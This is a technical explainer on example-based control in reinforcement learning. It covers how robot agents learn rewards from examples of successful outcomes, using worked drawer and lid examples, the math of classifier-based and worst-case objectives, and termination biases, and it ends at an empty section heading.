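# Learning rewards from examples of successful outcomes

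## Specifying a task by showing what success looks like

Example-based control is a form of reinforcement learning in which a person specifies a task with examples of its finished result. Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which an agent, such as a robot controller, improves by trial and error. Usually, a person writes a formula that gives the agent a number, called the reward, after every step, and the agent learns to collect as much reward as it can. In example-based control, the person instead supplies states in which the task is already done, such as pictures of an open drawer, and an algorithm derives the training signal from them. Most of the research is on robot arms, both simulated and physical.

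### One drawer, three specifications

Suppose a robot arm has to open a drawer. *Meta-World* (2019), a benchmark of 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, includes this one, with a written reward that is short by the standards of the field. The formula needs the positions of the gripper ($h$), the drawer handle ($o$) and the spot where the handle should end up ($t$):

$$R = 5\,\big[\,L(\text{distance from } o \text{ to } t) + L(\text{weighted distance from } h \text{ to } o)\,\big]$$

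The function $L$ equals 1 when the distance is within a small tolerance (2 cm for the handle, 1 cm for the gripper) and falls off smoothly beyond it, so a perfect state scores 10. The weighting counts horizontal misalignment of the gripper three times as heavily as vertical misalignment. A designer chose that factor, and nothing about drawers requires it. Other drawer rewards are longer. The code in *Going Beyond Heuristics by Imposing Policy Improvement as a Constraint* (2025) sums six terms, each with its own coefficient, for things like the rotation of the hand and the placement of each finger. It then adds bonuses at three stages of opening, and a final clause guards against "bad style".

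Such formulas can work well after enough labour. According to *Meta-World+* (2025), a later revision of the benchmark, the designers first wrote one reward, for carrying an object over a wall, and adapted it to the other tasks by removing steps. For some tasks, optimising the adapted reward never produced a high success rate. They then wrote 50 new rewards, mostly from scratch, and a standard algorithm reached roughly 90% success on at least 45 of the tasks. These formulas also depend on knowing positions, which a simulator provides but which someone has to measure on a physical robot. In *Variational Inverse Control with Events*, Fu, Singh and colleagues (2018) note that practitioners often resort to motion capture or purpose-built vision systems. They also repeat a textbook example of a reward that misses the designer's intention, in which a vacuum robot rewarded for picking up dirt can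 dump the dirt and pick it up again.

A demonstration removes the need for the formula. A person steers the arm to the handle, closes the gripper and pulls, while a computer records the whole trajectory of states, usually with the action taken at each one. The agent then learns to imitate the recording.

Success examples show the desired outcome without giving a reward formula or the steps to reach it. In *Replacing Rewards with Examples*, Eysenbach, Levine and Salakhutdinov (2021) specified the Meta-World drawer task this way. They set the simulated drawer to various open positions, put the gripper on the handle each time, and kept 200 of the resulting states as examples. The agent did about as well with only one example. These examples were lists of coordinates, but they used camera images for three other tasks.

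In *Efficient Imitation Without Demonstrations via Value-Penalized Auxiliary Control from Examples*, Ablett, Chan and colleagues (2024) also used this approach to teach a physical robot arm to open a drawer. The arm learned in about 100 minutes from 50 examples of the open drawer and 50 examples each of two simpler tasks, reaching and grasping. A simpler method that used only the examples of the open drawer did not solve the task.

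### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

At each time step $t$, the agent observes a state $s_t$ (an image, for a robot with a camera) and takes an action $a_t$, such as moving the gripper a centimetre to the left. The world then moves to a new state $s_{t+1}$. The triple $(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1})$ is called a transition. The agent chooses actions using a policy $\pi(a \mid s)$, which gives the probability of each action in each state.

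Learning aims to maximise the expected return, $\sum_t \gamma^t r_t$, where $r_t$ is the reward at step $t$. The discount factor $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. At $\gamma = 0.99$ a reward of 1 that arrives ten steps from now counts as 0.90, and one that arrives a hundred steps from now as 0.37. The value function $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the return the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows $\pi$ from then on. It obeys a recursion, the Bellman equation:

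$$Q^\pi(s,a) = r(s) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\big[Q^\pi(s',a')\big]$$

Here $s'$ and $a'$ are the next state and action, and $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over what might happen. The recursion allows temporal-difference learning, in which an algorithm corrects its estimate at one step using its estimate at the next, without waiting for the episode to end.

An on-policy algorithm learns from transitions that the current policy has just produced, then discards them. An off-policy algorithm can also learn from transitions that other policies produced, including earlier versions of its own policy. It stores transitions in a replay buffer and learns from random batches of them. In the *Meta-World* experiments, off-policy algorithms learned with substantially less data. This can save a lot of time on hardware, where a thousand steps took about four minutes in the experiments of Ablett and colleagues.

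Rewards are broadly either sparse or shaped. A sparse reward is 1 when the task is solved and 0 otherwise. For the Meta-World drawer, "solved" means that the handle is within 3 cm of its target. A shaped reward also credits progress, as the formula above does when the gripper nears the handle. With a sparse reward, an agent that never happens to open the drawer always receives zero and has nothing to learn from. Shaping eases this problem but adds terms that designers can get wrong.

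The last piece of machinery comes from ordinary supervised learning. A binary classifier takes a state and returns a number $C(s)$ between 0 and 1, its estimate that the state belongs to the positive class. Training adjusts it to lower the cross-entropy loss, where $y$ is the true label:

$$-\big[\,y \log C(s) + (1-y)\log(1-C(s))\,\big]$$

If the classifier returns 0.9 for a state with label 1, the loss is 0.11. If the label is 0, the loss is 2.30, so confident mistakes are penalized heavily. When the same state appears under both labels, the loss is lowest when the classifier returns the fraction of those labels that are positive. For a state that appears three times among the positives for each time among the negatives, that value is $C = 0.75$, which gives odds $C/(1-C)$ of 3. If the training set holds equal numbers of positives and negatives, those odds equal the density ratio, which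 is how many times more common the state is among the positives than among the negatives. Much of the later theory depends on interpreting a classifier's odds as this ratio.

### The objective

Let $e_t$ be a binary variable that equals 1 when the task is solved at time $t$. The chance that a state $s$ counts as success is $p(e=1 \mid s)$. It is a probability because a state may not show whether the task is solved, as when the gripper hides the gap at the top of the drawer. Fu and colleagues stress that the agent never has to observe the event. Their vacuum robot gets no signal that a room is clean and has to judge from its sensor readings.

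Which future time should count? Eysenbach and colleagues answer with the discounted future state distribution:

$$p^\pi(s_{t+} \mid s_t, a_t) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{\Delta=0}^{\infty} \gamma^\Delta\, p^\pi(s_{t+\Delta} = s_{t+} \mid s_t, a_t)$$

In words, we draw a random delay $\Delta$ with probability $(1-\gamma)\gamma^\Delta$, run the policy for that many steps, and look at where the agent is. The factor $(1-\gamma)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Short delays are more likely than long ones, and at $\gamma = 0.99$ the average delay is 99 steps.

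Example-based control is the problem of finding the policy that maximises the probability that $e = 1$ at such a random future time, averaged over the states in which the agent may start. Writing out the average gives

$$p^\pi(e_{t+}=1) = (1-\gamma)\;\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{\Delta=0}^{\infty}\gamma^\Delta\, p(e=1 \mid s_{t+\Delta})\Big]$$

The sum on the right is an ordinary discounted return in which the reward for a state is $p(e=1 \mid s)$. The constant factor in front doesn't affect which policy is best. Example-based control is therefore standard reinforcement learning with this reward function, which nobody has written down.

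The objective favours success that comes early and lasts. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that opens the drawer after three steps and leaves it open scores $0.9^3 = 0.73$. If the drawer slides shut one step later, the score drops to 0.07, because the drawer is then much less likely to be open at a randomly chosen time. A policy that always succeeds after ten steps scores 0.35, slightly below the 0.36 for one that succeeds after three steps half the time and never succeeds otherwise. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the reliable policy scores higher, at 0.90 against 0.49. The discount factor thus sets how much reliability the agent will trade for speed, and the person who supplies pictures of open drawers may not realise that someone has chosen it.

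Other papers define the goal differently. Fu and colleagues let the user ask for the event to happen at every step, at one chosen step, or at least once before the episode ends. For many tasks, "at least once" is closer to what people mean. Ablett and colleagues have the agent maximise the return from any reward function that scores the success examples at least as high as every state in the replay buffer. A constant reward would meet this condition, so the condition describes a family of methods more than it specifies a goal. The probabilistic definition does specify a goal, provided that $p(e=1 \mid s)$ is known.

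The agent doesn't know the reward, which is the probability of success given the state, $p(e=1 \mid s)$. It has transitions, which carry information about how the world behaves, and success examples, which are samples from $p(s \mid e=1)$, the distribution of states among successes. Computing the reward from this distribution requires a base rate that the examples don't contain, so every method has to make an assumption about it.

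### Success examples, demonstrations and single goals

A demonstrator has to be able to do the task with the robot's body or something close to it. Someone providing success examples only has to recognise the result. Eysenbach and colleagues give the case of a user with two arms and a robot with one, and suggest that users could also find examples by searching the internet. Eysenbach (2021) adds in *Recursive Classification*, a post for a general audience, that the user can be quite bad at the task, as long as they can look back and pick out the few moments when it happened to be solved. In one experiment, where the arm must clear an object off a table, the researchers even made the success images by a method unavailable to any arm, deleting the object from the simulation.

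For two tasks with a simulated hand, opening a door and hammering a nail, the same researchers took their success examples from the last 50 observations of recorded demonstrations. The results are relevant to whether the agent can learn from end states alone, but they provide little evidence of how much effort a user saves, because someone had already demonstrated the tasks.

The two kinds of data are also not interchangeable. When Eysenbach and colleagues gave their method states drawn at random from whole demonstrations, it failed. This is what the definition would suggest, because an arm halfway to the handle is a good step in a demonstration of opening a drawer, but the drawer is not yet open.

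Examples of success do not show how to achieve it. Ablett and colleagues point out that a picture of a loaded dishwasher carries no information about the long sequence of actions that loads it, and they compare such examples to sparse rewards for this reason. An advantage is that the agent cannot pick up a demonstrator's clumsy route, since it has no route to copy.

A set of success examples also differs from a goal state. In goal-conditioned reinforcement learning, the agent tries to reach one particular state, and example-based control reduces to that problem when the user supplies a single example. With several examples, the user can show that many states count as success, such as the drawer being open by 15 cm or by 20 cm, with the object beside it in any position. In one image-based task, the arm had to reach an object whose size changed from episode to episode. The agent could not change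 the size, so it could not reach any of the exact states in the success examples. The method of Eysenbach and colleagues still learned the task, which suggests that it had picked up something more general than a list of target states.

### Where the methods differ

Success examples supply only the positive class, so a classifier needs something to contrast them with. The simplest choice is to collect states from a policy that acts at random and label them failures. Fu and colleagues used this as their baseline, with equal numbers of successes and failures. Other methods use states that the learning agent has visited. Some of these may be successes, especially as the agent improves, so several methods treat them as unlabeled.

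Designers must also decide whether to keep updating the classifier once the policy starts to learn. A fixed classifier gives a steady reward, but the agent may reach states unlike anything in the training data and find some that score well without being successes. The survey *Physical AI* (2026) describes two responses. HIL-SERL, a system for training physical robots, fits a success classifier and adds examples to correct its errors. VICE, the method of Fu and colleagues, keeps retraining the classifier against states that the current policy visits. Learned success classifiers are part of current robotics practice. *PAKT* (2026) uses a separate one for each of its four assembly tasks and gives a reward of 1 whenever the classifier's score on the wrist-camera images exceeds 0.85.

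Both of those designs use the classifier as a reward model and pass its output to a standard algorithm. RCE (recursive classification of examples), by Eysenbach and colleagues, instead learns the chance of future success directly. The method in *Contrastive Example-Based Control* (Hatch, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2023) also does without a reward model, and learns an implicit model of where the agent will be many steps later.

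Hatch and colleagues work in the offline setting, where the agent has a fixed dataset and cannot gather more. If the agent overestimates the value of a state, it cannot go there to collect transitions that correct the estimate, as it could online. The error remains unless something already in the dataset contradicts it.

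## What success examples leave undetermined

Bayes' rule connects the reward, $p(e=1 \mid s)$, to the distribution that the success examples come from, $p(s \mid e=1)$. Eysenbach and colleagues write it with a subscript $U$ for the user who supplied the examples:

$$p(e=1 \mid s) = \frac{p_U(s \mid e=1)\; p_U(e=1)}{p_U(s)}$$

The examples give an estimate of $p_U(s \mid e=1)$. The user's overall success rate, $p_U(e=1)$, is unknown, but it scales every state's reward equally, so it doesn't affect which policy is best. The problem is the denominator, $p_U(s)$, which is how often the user visited state $s$, successfully or not. The agent has no data on it because the examples leave out the user's failures.

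### Two ways to close a lid

Suppose a user can press a lid onto a box in two ways, A and B. A camera image shows which way the user chose but not whether the lid has latched. The lid latches in 45 of 90 tries with A and 9 of 10 tries with B. The success examples then consist of 45 images of A and 9 of B.

With the full record, Bayes' rule gives the right answer. The overall success rate is 54 in 100, so the reward is $(45/54)(0.54)/0.90 = 0.50$ for A and $(9/54)(0.54)/0.10 = 0.90$ for B. An agent that has only the 54 images might assume that the user tried both methods equally often. It would then compute 0.90 for A and 0.18 for B, rating the worse method five times as high as the better one.

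More images of the same kind wouldn't help, because they would come in the same 5 to 1 proportion. Even an agent that knew there were 100 attempts in total could conclude only that the user tried A between 45 and 91 times, since each success took a separate attempt. The success rate could then be anywhere from 49% to 100% for A and from 16% to 100% for B.

A record of the failures would settle the matter, since 45 of the 46 failures came from A. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) uses data that includes failures. It trains a model on a signal given at the end of each attempt to predict the probability that the current attempt will eventually succeed, and uses that probability as the reward at each step. Someone has to produce the signal for every attempt, including the failed ones, whereas success examples don't need this labelling.

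### Assuming that the user and the agent visit the same states

Eysenbach and colleagues discuss two ways to fill the gap. The simpler is to assume that the user visited each state as often as it occurs in the agent's data. The reward for a state is then proportional to its frequency among the examples divided by its frequency in that data, a density ratio that the agent can estimate. The researchers say earlier methods, including VICE, made this assumption without stating it.

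In effect, it treats the user and the agent as having the same abilities and habits. Their counterexample is a robot that learns to tidy up. A person tends to put things on shelves at eye level, while the robot mostly handles the shelves near the floor. If 80% of the examples show the high shelf and 20% the low one, while the robot's data has them at 10% and 90%, the ratio of the two shares is 8 for the high shelf and 0.22 for the low one. The high shelf therefore appears 36 times as rewarding, although both are equally tidy and the high one may be much harder for the robot to reach.

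Eysenbach and colleagues report that their algorithm, RCE, succeeds in experiments that violate the assumption. In several of their simulated tasks, a program generated the examples by placing the object at a random position within the target area, so no user visited those states. This is fairly weak evidence, because when every example is a genuine success, an agent that prefers the wrong examples still completes the task, at worst by a harder route. In the lid example, by contrast, the wrong preference lowers the success rate.

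Hatch and colleagues make the same assumption explicitly and use it to define the reward as $r(s) = c\,p_*(s)/p_\tau(s)$, where $p_*$ is the frequency of a state among the examples, $p_\tau$ is its frequency in the agent's fixed dataset, and $c$ is a positive constant. They point out that this makes example-based control universal, because for any non-negative reward one can construct a set of examples that encodes it. They also infer from the formula that a user who collects examples arbitrarily has implicitly chosen a reward.

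When the number of states is finite, they describe that implicit reward as the number of times a state occurs among the examples. This agrees with their formula only if every state is equally common in the dataset. With the 54 lid images and a dataset split evenly between A and B, A's reward is five times B's. If the dataset is 90% A and 10% B, as the user's attempts were, B's reward is 1.8 times A's. The same examples can therefore specify opposite preferences depending on the dataset, which the user may never have looked at.

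### Assuming the worst about the user

The other option is to assume nothing about the user's visits and choose the policy that does best under the least favourable possibility. Eysenbach and colleagues call this robust example-based control. Let $d^\pi(s)$ be the policy's occupancy measure, the discounted share of time that it spends in state $s$, and let $q(s)$ stand for $p_U(s \mid e=1)$, the distribution of success examples. The objective is

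$$\max_\pi\; \min_{p_U}\; p(e=1)\int d^\pi(s)\,\frac{q(s)}{p_U(s)}\,ds$$

The inner minimisation has a closed solution. The visit frequencies $p_U$ must add up to 1, so we attach a multiplier $\lambda$ to that constraint and set the derivative with respect to $p_U(s)$ to zero:

$$-\frac{d^\pi(s)\,q(s)}{p_U(s)^2} + \lambda = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p_U(s) \propto \sqrt{d^\pi(s)\,q(s)}$$

The least favourable user is thus one who often visited the successful states that the agent also visits often, because frequent visits make each recorded success less impressive. Putting this $p_U$ back into the objective leaves

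$$p(e=1)\left(\int \sqrt{d^\pi(s)\,q(s)}\;ds\right)^2$$

The integral measures how much the two distributions overlap. It is directly related to the squared Hellinger distance, a standard measure of the difference between distributions that runs from 0 when they are identical to 2 when they share no states:

$$H^2[d^\pi, q] = \int \left(\sqrt{d^\pi(s)} - \sqrt{q(s)}\right)^2 ds = 2 - 2\int \sqrt{d^\pi(s)\,q(s)}\;ds$$

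The guaranteed value is therefore $p(e=1)\,(1 - H^2/2)^2$, and the policy that maximises it is the one whose occupancy measure is closest to the distribution of success examples. (The lemma in the paper gives the value as $1 - H^2/2$, without the square and the constant, but the same policy maximises both.)

For the lid, always using A has a guarantee of 0.45, and always using B has a guarantee of 0.09. The best guarantee, 0.54, comes from matching the proportions in the examples, using A five times in six and B once in six. Given what the user actually did, this mixture succeeds 57% of the time, compared with 50% for always using A and 90% for always using B. The worst-case agent gives up most of the benefit of B because it has no evidence that B works better.

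The derivation also gives a lower guarantee than it should in this example. The guarantee of 0.45 for A assumes that the user made all 100 attempts with A, but nine successes with B require at least nine attempts with B. That leaves at most 91 attempts with A, so the correct figure is 45/91, or about 0.49. The error arises because the minimisation allows success probabilities above 1, and so includes users who could not have produced the examples. Correcting it does not change the best policy in this case.

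Imitating successful attempts leads to the same mixture. In success conditioning, studied in *Success Conditioning as Policy Improvement* (2026), an agent collects trajectories, keeps those that reached the desired outcome and imitates their actions. If the 100 attempts with the lid were the agent's own, it would copy 45 uses of A and 9 of B, and its success rate would rise only from 54% to 57%. In *Imitating Past Successes can be Very Suboptimal*, Eysenbach, Udatha and colleagues (2022) found that a related family of methods, which label experience with the outcome it reached and then imitate it, may not improve the policy at all.

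### Covering many successes instead of the nearest

The worst-case objective also changes where the agent goes. Suppose a room has two equally large groups of success examples, one near the agent and one far away. One policy spends 80% of its time at the near group and the rest travelling. Another spends 35% at the near group, 25% at the far group and 40% travelling. If all the examples carry the same fixed reward, the first policy is better, by 0.80 to 0.60. The worst-case objective favors the second policy because it rewards squared overlap with the examples, which is 0.60 for the second policy and 0.40 for the first.

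Eysenbach and colleagues see an advantage in a policy that covers many success examples, because it keeps working if some of them later turn out to be mislabelled. But users don't always want that coverage. Someone who asks for an open drawer, for example, doesn't need the robot to try every width at which a drawer can be open.

They illustrate the difference with a 2D navigation task that has two such groups. When they ran RCE on a fixed, uniform set of transitions, the agent went straight to the closer group. They then ran it in rounds, periodically collecting new transitions with the current policy, and the final policy visited both groups. They hypothesize that when the agent visits a success state often, that state becomes common in the transition data, which lowers its density ratio and makes the neglected group more attractive. Visiting both groups resembles the robust solution, although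 RCE does not solve the max-min problem directly.

To support the link, the researchers prove that the robust policy is a fixed point of RCE run in rounds, under the strong assumption that some policy's occupancy measure equals the distribution of success examples. The density ratio is then the same everywhere, so every policy looks equally good and the agent has no reason to either keep or change its current one. The researchers call the result "quite weak". Such an agent would have to spend every time step in a success state, which is impossible in most environments because it first has to get there. They also have no proof that RCE converges to the fixed point. The case for RCE's robustness therefore rests mainly on the navigation example, which they describe as preliminary.

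Ma, Shen and colleagues (2022), in *Versatile Offline Imitation from Observations and Examples via Regularized State-Occupancy Matching*, reach a similar objective by another route. They start from the ordinary example-based objective and bound its logarithm from below:

$$\log \mathbb{E}_{d^\pi}\big[p(e=1 \mid s)\big] \;\geq\; -\mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \,\|\, q) + \mathrm{KL}(d^\pi \,\|\, p_U) + \log p_U(e=1)$$

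KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between distributions. The unknown visit frequencies appear only in the middle term. Because KL is never negative, the researchers can drop that term and still have a valid, though looser, bound. The remaining objective is to match the agent's occupancy measure to the distribution of success examples, as if imitating an expert who could "teleport" to a success state in one step.

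Dropping the term removes the unknown, but it also discards the information that would favour B. The missing term is 2.30 for an agent that always uses B and 0.11 for one that always uses A, because the user rarely tried B. The remaining bound is 0.45 for A and 0.09 for B, the same as the earlier worst-case guarantees. The two objectives differ when the agent travels, because the KL divergence is infinite if the agent ever passes through a state that cannot occur among the examples, while the Hellinger distance stays finite. Ma and colleagues estimate the density ratio with a trained classifier, which returns finite values in practice.

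Matching distributions is less problematic when the user has a single goal, because with only one rewarded state there are no relative weights to get wrong. *f-Policy Gradients* (2023) studies f-divergences, a family that includes the Hellinger distance and the KL divergence, for agents whose target distribution puts all its probability on one goal state.

### Three rewards from the same examples

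Researchers can also turn success examples into a reward by fitting a probability density to them. Nasiriany, Pong and colleagues (2021), in *DisCo RL*, use the logarithm of this density as the reward, so the agent seeks out states that resemble the examples. In the simplest version the density is a Gaussian with mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$, which gives, up to a constant,

$$r(s) = -\tfrac{1}{2}(s-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (s-\mu)$$

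The covariance determines how much each deviation lowers the reward. Suppose that across the examples one object's position varies by about 1 cm and another's by about 10 cm. A deviation of 2 cm then lowers the reward by 2 points for the first object and 0.02 for the second. The off-diagonal entries can express relations, such as that an object must be near a box wherever the box is.

Nasiriany and colleagues tested DisCo RL on three simulated tasks with 30 to 50 examples each. In one, a robot arm had to move a red object into a box and ignore three others. DisCo RL finished about as close to the goal as an agent trained on the true reward, while VICE often failed to learn. The researchers suggest that VICE may have needed more examples, since its developers had used hundreds to thousands. The tests used fixed sets of examples and did not measure how the habits of the person who chose them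 affect the result.

Those habits enter through the density. Rearranging Bayes' rule gives

$$p_U(s \mid e=1) = \frac{p(e=1 \mid s)\,p_U(s)}{p_U(e=1)}$$

so a state scores highly either because it is likely to be a success or because the user went there often. If a user always leaves the red object in the same corner of the box out of habit, the fitted variance is small and the agent has to hit that corner.

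A success classifier divides this density by the frequency of the state in a comparison set, which we can call $m(s)$. With balanced classes, the odds of an ideal classifier are

$$\frac{C(s)}{1-C(s)} = \frac{p(e=1 \mid s)\,p_U(s)}{p_U(e=1)\,m(s)}$$

The user's habits cancel only if $m(s) = p_U(s)$, meaning that the comparison set contains states in the same proportions as the user visited them. For the lid, the three rewards are as follows.

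| Reward | A | B | Assumption needed to recover the true preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Density of success examples | 0.83 | 0.17 | The user tried A and B equally often |
| Classifier odds, comparison set split 50/50 | 1.67 | 0.33 | The user tried A and B equally often |
| Classifier odds, comparison set split 90/10 | 0.93 | 1.67 | The user tried A nine times as often as B |
| $p(e=1 \mid s)$ | 0.50 | 0.90 | None, but the examples alone don't determine it |

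Only the last two rows favour B. Eysenbach and colleagues use a similar comparison to argue that earlier methods need extra assumptions to solve example-based control, whereas their method, RCE, is guaranteed to find the optimal policy. But that guarantee depends on the assumption that the user's visits match the agent's data. Under the same assumption, the odds of a success classifier are proportional to $p(e=1 \mid s)$, so RCE's advantage on this point is that its assumption is explicit.

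Even if the user visited all states equally often, DisCo RL would maximise the average log probability of success, which can favour a policy that succeeds less often. A policy that always ends in a state with a 50% chance of success scores $-0.69$ on this objective. A policy that ends half the time in a state where success is certain and half the time in a state with a 10% chance succeeds 55% of the time, but scores $-1.15$.

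Nasiriany and colleagues also show that their formulation can express any reward that depends on the state if the user chooses a density proportional to $e^{r(s)}$. Hatch and colleagues claim the same for theirs, but their examples should be proportional to $r(s)$ when the dataset is uniform. A state worth 2 points should therefore appear about 2.7 times as often as a state worth 1 point in Nasiriany's scheme, but twice as often in Hatch's. A user would have to know which algorithm will receive the examples before choosing how many of each kind to supply.

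Setting the rewards by hand has the same problem. Ablett and colleagues note that an algorithm can skip the classifier and give success examples a reward of 1 and all other states a reward of 0. But the lid images can occur both among the examples and in the agent's own data. If training draws equally from the two sets, the average reward for a state is the fraction of its appearances that come from the examples, which is what an ideal classifier would return. When A and B are equally common in the agent's data, A averages 0.63 and B 0.25. When A makes up 90% of that data and B 10%, A averages 0.48 and B 0.63.

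## Success classifiers trained before the policy

The simplest way to use success examples is to train a classifier to separate them from failed states, freeze it before the policy starts to learn, and use its output as the reward. The practical reason, given in *End-to-End Robotic Reinforcement Learning without Reward Engineering* (2019), is that reinforcement learning needs too many episodes for anyone to label each outcome by hand, but a person can label a fixed set of images in advance.

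### What an ideal classifier computes

Let $p_S(s)$ be the distribution of success examples and $q(s)$ the distribution of negatives. With equal numbers of each, the average cross-entropy loss of a classifier $D$ is

$$-\tfrac{1}{2}\int \big[\,p_S(s)\log D(s) + q(s)\log(1-D(s))\,\big]\,ds$$

An ideal classifier can set its output for each state independently, so we can minimise the loss one state at a time. Setting the derivative with respect to $D(s)$ to zero gives

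$$\frac{p_S(s)}{D(s)} - \frac{q(s)}{1-D(s)} = 0 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad D(s) = \frac{p_S(s)}{p_S(s)+q(s)}$$

If there are $k$ negatives for every success example, $kq(s)$ replaces $q(s)$, which lowers the output everywhere that both distributions are positive.

Whoever collects the negatives chooses $q$ and therefore affects the reward. Suppose that 90% of the success images show a fully open drawer, and 10%, included by mistake, show one a centimetre short of fully open. The negatives come from a robot moving at random, and 98% show a closed drawer, 1% a drawer a centimetre short and 1% a fully open one. The ideal classifier returns 0.99 for the fully open drawer and 0.91 for the one a centimetre short, so the agent gains little reward by pulling the drawer the last centimetre.

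Now suppose an operator keeps the same success examples but replaces many of the closed drawers among the negatives with drawers that stop short, so that the negatives are 59% closed, 40% short and 1% open. The open drawer still scores 0.99, but the score for the one that stops short drops to 0.20.

### Turning the output into a reward

Researchers have used several formulas to convert $D$ into a reward. With natural logarithms, they give these values:

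| Reward | $D=0.01$ | $D=0.5$ | $D=0.9$ | $D=0.99$ | Possible signs |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $D$ | 0.01 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.99 | Positive |
| $\log D$ | −4.61 | −0.69 | −0.11 | −0.01 | Negative |
| $-\log(1-D)$ | 0.01 | 0.69 | 2.30 | 4.61 | Positive |
| $\log D - \log(1-D)$ | −4.60 | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | Both |
| 1 if $D > 0.85$, otherwise 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | Zero or positive |

All five formulas rank states in the same order, apart from ties under the threshold. They can still rank policies differently, because a policy collects rewards over many steps and the formulas weight good and bad steps differently.

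The robot-learning library described in *SERL* (Luo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) uses $\log D$ as its reward, as does the 2019 pipeline. In the framework of Fu and colleagues, the sum of these rewards along a trajectory can be interpreted as the log probability that the task is solved at every step, because that probability is the product of the probabilities at each step. A single bad step can therefore lower the sum sharply. One step at $D = 0.01$ lowers it as much as about 44 steps at $D = 0.9$.

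The formula $-\log(1-D)$ does the reverse. It barely distinguishes between poor states, but it adds 2.3 points when $D$ rises from 0.9 to 0.99. Adding the two formulas gives the log-odds, which for an ideal classifier with balanced classes equal $\log\,(p_S(s)/q(s))$.

A threshold discards all of these gradations and leaves a sparse reward. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) chose this kind of reward for HIL-SERL, the successor to SERL, because shaped rewards take time to design for each task and are sometimes infeasible.

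### Rewards that discourage finishing

Robots usually train in episodes, which may end when the task is done, when time runs out or when something goes wrong. Most implementations treat the end of an episode as a reward of zero at every later step. Ending is therefore worse than continuing if all other rewards are positive, and better if they are all negative.

Suppose the reward is the classifier's output $D$ and the episode ends when the drawer is open. An arm that holds the drawer almost open, in a state where $D = 0.5$, receives a reward of 0.5 at every step. With $\gamma = 0.99$, the discounted return is $0.5/(1-0.99) = 50$ if the episode never times out. Pulling the drawer fully open ends the episode with a single reward of 1, so the agent learns to keep the drawer almost open instead.

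With $\log D$ as the reward, every step gives a negative reward, so the agent can increase its return by ending the episode early. Suppose an episode also ends when the arm hits a safety limit, in a state where $D = 0.01$. Hitting the limit immediately gives a return of $-4.6$, while opening the drawer after 20 steps in states where $D = 0.5$ gives $-12.6$, so training favors hitting the limit.

*Discriminator-Actor-Critic* (Kostrikov, Agrawal and colleagues, 2018) analysed this bias in adversarial imitation learning, where a classifier learns to tell a demonstrator's actions from the agent's and continues to train alongside the policy. Its smallest example has two states and a goal. The demonstrator moves from state 1 to state 2 and then to the goal. Another policy moves from state 1 to state 2, back to state 1, to state 2 again and then to the goal.

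An ideal classifier trained on these two trajectories returns 0.5 for the move from 1 to 2, 0 for the move back, and 2/3 for the final move. With $-\log(1-D)$ as the reward, these moves earn 0.69, 0 and 1.10. At $\gamma = 0.99$, the demonstrator's path has a return of 1.78, while the path with the detour has a return of 2.44. The direct path would have the higher return only if the first move's reward were less than about 2% of the last move's, but it is 63%. If the designer froze the classifier at these values, going back and forth between 1 and 2 forever would have a return of 35.

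The bias can also make a reward look better than it is. On the Hopper benchmark, where a simulated one-legged robot has to keep hopping, Kostrikov and colleagues used an untrained classifier that always returned 0.5. Each step earned the same positive reward, so the agent learned to avoid falling. It reached about a third of the demonstrator's score and did better than an agent that copied the demonstrations directly. But when the task was to reach or push a block as quickly as possible, the reward $-\log(1-D)$ failed completely, even with 600 human demonstrations.

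A log-odds reward can be positive or negative, but it can still teach the agent to end episodes sooner. Kostrikov and colleagues point out that this happens early in training, when the classifier easily recognises the agent's behaviour and most rewards are therefore negative. A frozen classifier creates the same incentive whenever the states on the way to success score below 0.5.

Their remedy is to give the time after the end of an episode its own reward. The episode moves into an absorbing state, which leads only to itself, and the classifier learns a reward for that state as it does for any other. If the final state earns $r(s_T)$ and the absorbing state earns $r_a$ per step, ending the episode is worth

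$$r(s_T) + \frac{\gamma\, r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

If both rewards are 1, opening the drawer is worth 100, compared with 50 for hovering. This also fits the objective of example-based control, which favours lasting success. Giving no reward after the episode ends amounts to assuming that the drawer closes again. Kostrikov and colleagues found that putting the formula directly into the algorithm was much less stable than training the value function on transitions that loop back to the absorbing state.

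Their implementation gives the classifier the same input for every absorbing state, so the reward after an episode ends doesn't depend on how it ended. Someone using success examples on a task that can also end in a crash would need to distinguish the two endings and give the lasting reward only after a success.

Thresholding is simpler. With a cutoff of 0.85, an agent that hovers at $D = 0.5$ gets no reward. If the episode also ends at the first reward, the total reward is at most 1, and discounting makes an early success worth more than a late one. Luo and colleagues attribute the speed of HIL-SERL's policies to discounting. Those policies took 5.4 seconds per task on average, compared with 9.6 for policies that imitated human data. But with thresholding, the agent gets no reward for partial progress, and a failed state that scores 0.86 gets the same reward as a real success.

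### States that neither set contains

The formula for the ideal classifier is undefined at states where $p_S$ and $q$ are both zero. These states add nothing to the loss, so training does not constrain the output there. A neural network still returns a number, which depends on how it extrapolates from its training states.

Suppose every success image shows an open drawer with the gripper on the handle, and the negatives come from a robot that moves at random and never touches the handle. "The drawer is open" and "the gripper is on the handle" both separate the two sets perfectly, so the loss does not favor the first rule. If the network learns the second, it will classify a closed drawer with the gripper on its handle as a success.

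Mistaking a failure for a success might be a rare error in ordinary classification. In reinforcement learning, the policy changes to reach states that score well, so training pushes it toward these errors. The frozen classifier keeps rewarding the states it misjudges, and the policy visits them more often. Luo and colleagues warn of such "adversarial" states in *SERL*. Their library also offers VICE, which did better than a frozen classifier in the simulated tasks of Fu and colleagues.

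High accuracy on held-out images gives limited protection against false successes, because those images usually come from the same collection as the training images, and the policy will reach situations that collection doesn't cover. Small error rates also add up over an episode. If one failed frame in 1,000 passes the threshold and errors are independent, 14% of failed 150-step episodes will contain at least one false success. At one frame in 100, 78% will. Real errors tend to cluster, so these figures are rough, but they help explain why an operator might keep improving a classifier that is already 95% accurate.

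### Current practice on robots

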